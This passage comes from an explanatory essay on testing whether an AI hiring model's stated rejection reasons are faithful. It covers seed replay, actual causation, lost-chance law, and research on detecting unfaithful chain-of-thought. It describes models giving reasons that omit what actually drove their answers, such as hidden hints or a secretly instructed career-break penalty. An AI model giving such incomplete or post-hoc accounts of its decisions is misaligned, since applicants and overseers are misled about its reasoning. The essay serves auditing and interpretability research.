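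They propose keeping the meaning of the choice constant instead, such as whether it was cautious. In one test, they altered GPT-2 XL so that it wrote biographies as if about women, and compared the professions before and after. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level replay and in 4% with their method. But their method uses the original profession as an input, so it should do well on a test of whether the profession stays the same. Someone must also choose which meaning to preserve. The criticism does not affect the one-word case, where "reject" means the same thing in both versions, but it is a good reason to distrust replay of a long rationale.

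### What a stored seed settles

If the employer recorded the seed and can reproduce the arithmetic exactly, an engineer can delete the break from the file and run it again with the same random numbers. This shows definitively what this software would have written from the edited text and those numbers, without needing bounds or an assumed sampler.

Chatzi and colleagues warn that reusing a seed is not enough if an experimenter feeds part of the original output back into the model, because the random numbers restart and no longer match the token positions. Editing the CV avoids this problem, provided the software uses its random numbers in the same way for both versions.

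A stored seed doesn't show which edited text is the right one. The engineer could remove the break in several ways, and the same seed might produce an interview for one version and a rejection for another. A paraphrase that keeps the break might also produce an interview. The engineer should therefore replay the seed on several versions of each kind. If every version without the break led to an interview and every paraphrase with it led to a rejection, that would be good evidence that the break decided this run. A mixed result would suggest that almost any change to the text could have reversed the verdict.

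### Two reasons that were each enough

Knowing the draw doesn't help if the decision was overdetermined. Suppose a different model's rejection rates for the applicant's file are as follows.

| Version of the file | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95% |
| Career break removed | 95% |
| Management experience added | 95% |
| Both changes | 20% |

Removing the break alone makes no difference, and neither does adding management experience alone. The but-for test therefore suggests that neither weakness caused the rejection. Yet the model usually accepts the file when both changes are made. Testing only one change at a time would miss this, so experimenters should always test both changes together when neither has an effect alone.

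The probability of necessity is between 79% and 84% for the two weaknesses together, so we can be fairly confident that the pair was necessary for this rejection, without assuming anything about the draw. For the break alone, the probability is at most 5%.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an account of actual causation in 2005 that deals with such cases. On their account, a factor can be a cause of an outcome even if removing it would not have changed the outcome in the actual circumstances. Removing it only has to change the outcome when the other circumstances are altered in some permitted way. The alteration must not prevent the outcome while the factor is still present, and a cause must not include unnecessary factors.

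To apply this to the break, we first add management experience to the file. The model still rejects it, so this change is permitted. We then remove the break as well, and the model accepts the file. The break was therefore a cause of the rejection, and repeating the test with the two weaknesses swapped shows that the lack of management experience was a cause too. Halpern's 2015 revision allows other circumstances to be held only at their actual values. Under that revision, the two weaknesses together are the cause, and each is part of it.

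On either version, "no evidence of managing staff" names something that contributed to the rejection, so the rationale is incomplete but not unsound. The applicant can complain that it omits the break but cannot call it a pretext.

Halpern and Pearl's account applies to one situation with all the chance factors fixed, so for a model at temperature 1 we again need the draw or a probability. It also requires a description of how the system works inside. Suppose an employer uses two filters. The first rejects the applicant for lacking management experience, so the file never reaches the second, which rejects people with breaks. Under Halpern and Pearl's account, only the missing experience would have caused the rejection. But the four versions of the file would give the same pattern of results as before, so re-running them could not distinguish this system from one in which both weaknesses contributed.

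### Whether the draw is the right target

An applicant could reply that there is no need to reconstruct the draw. On this view, the system wronged them by reducing their chance of an interview from 45% to 30% because of something it didn't disclose, and the random number that came up afterwards is irrelevant.

The argument is strongest for two people with identical files. The software drew 0.60 for one and 0.30 for the other, and rejected both. In the same-number column, the first person would have got an interview without the break, but the second would still have been rejected. Yet the employer treated them in exactly the same way, and it would be strange if only the first had a good complaint because of a number that neither could influence.

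The employer might argue that the rationale was right to omit the break because it made no difference in the second person's case. But if a factor should be left out when it probably didn't decide the run, the employer had even less reason to cite the lack of management experience. In the main example, adding management experience lowered the rejection rate only from 70% to 68%. With the same random number, the missing experience would have been necessary for only 2 of every 70 rejections, compared with 15 for the break.

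Courts have sometimes treated a lost chance as a loss in its own right. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), an English court upheld damages of £100 for a woman who missed the final stage of a competition for acting jobs because the organiser had not given her a reasonable opportunity to attend. There were 50 finalists for 12 jobs, so she would probably not have won one. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The Supreme Court of Washington let the claim proceed, although the patient would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis. Other American courts have rejected such claims.

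The main objection is that people normally complain about what happened to them, not about what might have happened. If raising someone's risk of rejection is enough to justify a complaint, an applicant who got an interview despite the break has the same complaint as one who didn't. Supporters can accept this and say that the two are owed different remedies, because the applicant who got the interview was treated worse than they should have been but lost nothing that needs compensation. Critics may reasonably doubt that this is much of a wrong.

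A higher risk of rejection also can't be wrong in itself, since every legitimate requirement raises somebody's risk. The complaint has to be that the employer's stated reasons omitted one that mattered. That complaint is about the rationale, so it doesn't depend on the draw. It only requires evidence that the break affected the model's answer, which the 15-point difference provides.

Accepting the reply would therefore change what the applicant has to prove. Running each version 200 times, with suitable controls, could be enough to show that the break reduced their chances. The applicant would still need the employer's prompt, model and settings, but not the seed. However, they could no longer claim that they would have been interviewed without the break.

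The remedy would change too. In every 100 runs of this file, the break causes a net loss of 15 interviews. If a court accepted a 21% probability that the break decided the case, but required proof that it more likely than not did, none of the 70 rejected applicants with such a file would receive anything. If the court awarded each of them the full value of an interview, the employer would pay for 70 interviews when its system had caused a net loss of 15. Awarding each of them 21% of that value would match the total loss. An applicant who mainly wants a corrected explanation or a fresh decision doesn't need this calculation.

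But the reply doesn't help with overdetermined decisions. If the model rejects the file 95% of the time with or without the break, the break has not raised this applicant's risk of rejection. To explain why a rationale that omits the break is misleading, the applicant still needs the version with both changes and an account of causation that goes beyond the but-for test.

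## Whether any test of a single rationale can be checked against the truth

Testing a rationale by re-running the applicant's file takes hundreds of runs and the employer's cooperation. Some researchers are working on a quicker method, a detector that classifies a single rationale as faithful or unfaithful. If it worked, the applicant could submit the CV and the sentence "no evidence of managing staff" and find out whether that sentence was faithful.

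Most of this research uses reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers a quiz question. A trace is in effect a long rationale written before the decision. *SIFT* (2026) treats each trace as either faithful or unfaithful. A trace is faithful if the computation it describes produced the answer, and unfaithful if something else did, such as a feature of the question that the trace omits. A detector estimates how likely the trace is to be faithful, then classifies it by comparing that estimate with a threshold.

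To measure how often the verdicts are right, researchers need ground truth, meaning traces whose faithfulness they already know. They can't get it by inspecting the model, because its internal calculations are billions of multiplications, none of which is labeled as a reason. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) called the lack of ground truth a main challenge for an older kind of explanation, which scores each part of the input by its importance.

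In place of the truth, researchers use expert labels of traces or construct cases in which they know what influenced the answer because they planted it.

### Expert labels

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 traces from four models that have since been superseded (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The questions covered logic, general knowledge, maths and biology. Two experts labelled every trace independently, discussed the ones they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and then cross-checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle. In the end, they labelled more than 300 traces "unfaithful".

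Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could not see the model's real reasoning either. The experts looked for eight signs in the text. Some suggested that the model had started from an answer and justified it afterwards, and others that the steps did not really connect the question to the answer. The most common signs were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanations (20%).

The two experts' final labels agreed closely. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

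κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Multiplied by 100, it came to between 81 and 97, depending on the subject. But this was after the discussions, and kappa only measures consistency. Two people can agree that a trace skips a step without knowing whether the step mattered to the model. They would probably also agree that "no evidence of managing staff" shows none of the eight signs, and they would agree on this whether or not the career break had caused the rejection.

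The labels are also less settled than the kappa suggests. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a version of the data released in May 2026. That version has 107 unfaithful traces with correct answers, while the original paper counted 185 in a smaller set. It gives each trace two separate labels for faithfulness, and the two labels conflict in 56 of 1,303 cases. Until July 2026, its documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers.

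### How eleven detectors scored

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detectors against their labels. Some change part of the trace, for example by adding a mistake or deleting steps, and check whether the answer changes. Others use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Two use another language model to judge the trace.

The main score is F1. If *P* is the share of flagged traces that the experts called unfaithful, and *R* is the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags, then

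F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The table shows F1, multiplied by 100, for the two open models, averaged over the four subjects.

| Detectors | Average F1 | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 35 to 47 |
| Predictability of the wording | 37 | 6 to 56 |
| Changes to the trace or the answer options (five detectors) | 42 | 14 to 67 |
| Token probabilities (two detectors) | 42 | 10 to 76 |
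| Another language model as judge (two detectors) | 68 | 51 to 79 |

Random guessing is a weak baseline. In the later release, about 35% of these two models' traces are labeled unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every trace would score about 52, and only the judges clearly score higher than that.

Shen and colleagues also conclude that stronger models write more deceptively plausible traces, which are harder to classify, but their scores support this only weakly. The better judge's F1 averaged 72 on the two open models and 52 on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. However, F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer, and the F1 for random guessing fell from 40 to 25. The judge's lead over guessing therefore shrank only from 32 points to 28.

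### Right and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues suspected that detectors were mostly detecting wrong answers. They used a different score, AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful traces ended in a wrong answer, compared with 29% of the faithful ones. Suppose someone ignores the reasoning and simply calls wrong answers suspicious. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is

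0.5 + (0.69 − 0.29)/2 = 0.70.

The reported figure for the main sample is 0.696. None of the measures based on editing traces, token probabilities or logical structure did better, but a GPT-4o-mini judge with a single fixed prompt scored 0.782 overall. The judge scored 0.830 on traces with right answers but only 0.679 on those with wrong answers, where none of the other measures reliably beat chance.

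The experts could probably tell which answers were wrong, which may partly explain the 69%, because a trace that leads to a wrong answer is easier to distrust. The share was about 52% in the original paper's count. Angdembay and colleagues accept both points but put more weight on the gap between right and wrong answers, which remained when they used the data's other label.

One standard measure ranked the traces backwards. It deletes each step of the trace in turn and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer *a*:

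(1/*T*) Σ |*P*(*a* | whole trace) − *P*(*a* | trace without step *i*)|,

where *T* is the number of steps. A large change is supposed to mean that the model relied on its stated steps. But the measure had an AUROC of 0.349, so in about 65% of pairs it rated the unfaithful trace as the more faithful one. The proposed explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while a justification built around a fixed answer falls apart without it.

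The result is hard to apply to hiring, where there is often no right answer. Two sensible recruiters could disagree about whether to interview the applicant for the team lead job. Without a right answer, the detectors lose much of the signal they were using, and we can't tell whether the judge would perform as it did on right answers or as it did on wrong ones.

The judge may also have been partly detecting wrong answers rather than unfaithful reasoning, since its suspicion scores predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684. In hiring, such a judge might flag the rationale that overlooks six supervised technicians because the rejection looks mistaken, even though the rationale may well be faithful. It would be less likely to flag the same rationale for a CV with no management experience, even if the career break had caused the rejection.

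### Cases with a planted reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) avoid expert labels by changing what a model treats as true. For example, they make one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

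A measure passes if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. The share of pairs it gets right is its diagnosticity, a term from *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). If *u* is the faithful explanation in a pair, *v* the unfaithful one and *F* the measure, the diagnosticity is

*D* = *P*(*F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*)).

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on four tasks and two small models, for eight settings in total. No measure was significantly above 0.5 in all eight. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and only five of its eight scores were significantly above 0.5. Results also varied between models. On the fact-checking task, the measure that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 for one model and 0.28 for the other.

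A measure that inserts a random word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it scored zero in every setting. The applicant's edits work in a similar way, but the zeros are probably weak evidence about whether such edits can reveal an influence. The scoring treats a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no measure will often give both explanations the same result. Replacing yes-or-no scores with graded ones sharply raised the results of four other measures, in one case from 0.008 to 0.824.

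The planted reasons were not fully certain either. Zaman and Srivastava checked them by testing whether the wording of the faithful explanation was more predictable to each altered model than that of the unfaithful one. It nearly always was in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in a task about analogies. They also wrote most of the explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often left out the planted fact.

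Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva again tested measures against constructed ground truth in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026). Angdembay and colleagues report that measures that alter the text had AUROCs below 0.5 in that study, so the backwards ranking does not depend on one set of expert labels.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a different construction, which could suit hiring systems with scorecards. The model writes an intermediate structure, and a fixed rule computes the decision that the structure implies. Researchers first check that the model's own decision matches the rule's. They then alter the structure and check that the model's decision changes as the rule requires, because a model might reach the right decision by a shortcut from the input. In hiring, this would show whether the model follows its scorecard, but not whether the career break lowered the scores.

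A more drastic approach is to build a model that has to use its stated reasons. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a model to rely on its reasoning and then stop the answer from drawing directly on the question. But the model computes its internal representation of the reasoning while it can still see the question, so information about a career break could reach the verdict without appearing in the written reasoning. They report that faithfulness improved by 37% on average. Two of the measures behind that figure, replacing the reasoning with dots and cutting it short, scored above 0.5 in only four and two, respectively, of the eight settings in the results above.

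### Whether planted influences resemble real ones

A detector could do well on planted influences and still fail on ordinary ones. Angdembay and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. If planted and ordinary unfaithfulness are alike inside the model, a probe trained on the planted kind should also detect the traces the experts called unfaithful.

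They planted unfaithfulness in two ways. In the first, they told a model the correct answer to a maths problem and asked for convincing reasoning that led to it. Probes could distinguish these traces from real solutions in all seven models tested, but this success did not transfer to expert-labelled traces in the two models that had them. In Llama, the probes' average AUROC was 0.431 on traces with wrong answers and 0.557 on those with right answers, neither reliably better than chance.

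In the second, they took problems the model had got wrong and added a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by the correct answer. They kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. Llama probes trained on these traces did carry over weakly to expert-labelled traces with wrong answers (average AUROC of 0.616, *p* = 0.017), but the equivalent Qwen probes did not. So the kind of planted unfaithfulness that was easiest to detect was also the kind that least resembled what the experts had labelled.

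Chance variation between runs also affects the hint traces. When the model attempted the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them. Many of the switches could therefore have happened without the hint, so the label "caused by the hint" is uncertain for any single trace.

In hiring, the influence may also be weaker than a hint that gives away the whole answer. A career break might change the rejection rate by a few points alongside many other influences. To check their audit, Arcuschin and colleagues planted factors by instructing the model to use them, and the audit usually found those factors. Their method counts changed decisions, so it depends less than a probe does on how the influence arises. But a model following an instruction may apply a factor more consistently than one with a slight learned preference, which would make the factor easier to find.

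### Evidence from inside the model

Some newer detectors use the model's internal activity as well as its text. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, start with circuit tracing, which replaces part of the model with a more readable approximation and follows how features of the input contribute to the output. Their detector builds one graph from these contributions and another from the model's representation of the sentences it wrote. A large difference between the graphs counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

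The detector was 69% to 78% accurate across the four subjects in FaithCoT-Bench, with F1 scores from about 61 to 80. The paper's two results tables swap the figures for maths and biology, but the range is the same. The only model tested was Llama 3.1 8B. Calling every trace faithful would have been right about 65% of the time for the benchmark's two open models, so the detector's improvement is modest.

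The researchers still needed ground truth when they looked inside the model, because they trained the detector on the experts' labels and scored it against them. Internal activity helped predict which traces the experts marked as unfaithful. If the experts missed a hidden influence because the text looked sound, the detector learned to treat that case as faithful.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) adds tests of its detector on BonaFide, a dataset from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.743, compared with 0.610 for methods based on token probabilities. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unfaithful traces that a detector flags and the share of faithful ones that it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

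Researchers can also intervene in the model's internal activity and measure the effect, which doesn't require labels. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that splits this activity into features that roughly correspond to concepts. They identified the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first, then switched them off and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. Switching off the same number of other features, chosen at random, had almost no effect.

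The amount of overlap between the two ways of answering poorly predicted how much that overlap mattered. Cases with above-average overlap were only about 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average effect. In a case study, some features that mattered did not appear in the written reasoning at all. A detector that only compares the text with internal activity could therefore miss the features that drive the answer.

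In the applicant's case, an experimenter could look for features in the model that respond to the career break, switch them off and see whether "reject" becomes less likely. This would avoid some side effects of editing the CV, such as an unexplained gap between jobs. But it requires the model's parameters, which an employer renting the model through an online interface doesn't have. The features also may not match the concept neatly, and switching one off could disturb something else.

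### From a flag to a probability

Even an accurate detector makes mistakes, so interpreting a flag means calculating the probability that the flagged rationale is unfaithful. Suppose 26% of an employer's rationales are unfaithful, the same share as in the released benchmark data (340 of 1,303). Suppose also that a detector flags 75% of unfaithful rationales (its sensitivity) and clears 70% of faithful ones (its specificity). Its balanced accuracy is 0.725, close to the newest result above.

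Of 1,000 rationales, 260 are unfaithful and the detector flags 195 of them. It also flags 222 of the 740 faithful ones. A flagged rationale is therefore unfaithful with probability

195 / (195 + 222) ≈ 47%.

The flag nearly doubles the probability that the rationale is unfaithful, but the rationale is still more likely to be faithful than not. The absence of a flag could be more useful to an employer, because only 65 of the 583 unflagged rationales (11%) are unfaithful.

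The answer depends heavily on the starting share. Sensitivity is 75% throughout the next table. The second column uses the illustrative detector, and the last two show the specificity a detector would need for a flagged rationale to be unfaithful with the given probability.

| Unfaithful rationales | Probability after a flag | Specificity for more than 50% | Specificity for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
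| 10% | 22% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 26% | 47% | 74% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 71% | 25% | 96.1% |

A slightly better detector would therefore meet the civil standard of proof if the 26% figure were right. But that figure comes from quiz questions, and finding the share for a particular employer requires ground truth that nobody has.

The share of traces that are unfaithful to begin with can matter more than the quality of the detector. Suppose the scores from GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Two Regimes*, follow bell curves of equal width for faithful and unfaithful traces, and we choose thresholds that flag 75% of the unfaithful ones. Its specificity would then be 75% on right answers, where its AUROC is 0.830, and 49% on wrong answers, where its AUROC is 0.679. Yet a flag would be correct only 32% of the time on right answers, compared with 55% on wrong answers, because the experts called 14% of the right-answer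 traces unfaithful and 45% of the wrong-answer ones.

To prove a case without other evidence, a detector would have to give false alarms very rarely on rationales like the applicant's, from the employer's own model and prompt. To be 95% confident that its specificity is at least 98.6%, we would have to run it on about 215 rationales known to be faithful without a single false alarm. Finding those rationales may be the hardest part, because to know that a rationale is faithful, we have to rule out every important influence it doesn't mention. It is easier to create a rationale known to be incomplete, since planting one hidden influence is enough.

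A detector that has only the CV and the rationale can estimate how often similar rationales for similar CVs are unfaithful, but it cannot determine whether a particular one is. Suppose two employers' models reject the same CV and give the same reason, "no evidence of managing staff". One model rejected it for a career break, which the employer had secretly told it to penalise, and the other really did reject it for lack of management experience. The detector must give both rationales the same score because its inputs are identical, although only the second is faithful.

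A flag also doesn't identify the hidden factor. An applicant who could prove that the rationale was unfaithful would still have to show that the hidden factor was the career break.

### Checking the re-run experiment

The experiments on the applicant's own file depend less on ground truth. When an experimenter removes the break and rejections fall from 70% to 55%, the fall directly measures how the edit affects the system, given suitable controls, rather than indicating some hidden quantity.

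Some researchers go further and define faithfulness by such results. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that nobody has access to truly faithful explanations. It identifies a word that influences the model's prediction and treats an explanation built around that word as "pseudo-ground truth". The test then can't be checked against anything independent, because faithfulness is defined as passing it. This definition is convenient for training models, but a court might reasonably ask why it should accept it.

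*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because asking for an explanation can change a model's performance. But an experimenter can measure how the employer's complete system, including its request for a rationale, responds to a career break.

We can also check whether an experimenter's method works on the employer's system. Suppose a colleague prepares 20 copies of the system and gives ten of them a hidden instruction to be less favourable to people who list chess as a hobby. The experimenter, who doesn't know which ten, tests each copy by removing chess from a CV. If the experimenter identifies 19 of the 20 copies correctly, that would be good evidence that the method can detect an influence of that size and rarely reports one that isn't there. The colleague should make the effect about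 as large as the one in dispute, because a method that finds a 60-point penalty could still miss a 15-point one.

This check shows that the method can measure tendencies, but not that it can find the cause of one past rejection. Replaying a run from its stored seed comes closest to ground truth for a single case. An employer that had logged the seeds for 1,000 rejections of people with career breaks could replay each run without the break and record which verdicts changed. Researchers could then label a rationale incomplete if the verdict changed and the rationale had not mentioned the break, without relying on how it reads.

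Those labels would give detectors a much more relevant test than quiz questions do. They would still cover only the factors someone thought to remove, and some would depend on how the experimenter filled the gap in the CV. The labels would be most trustworthy for systems that give the verdict before the reasons, where a replay is easiest to interpret.
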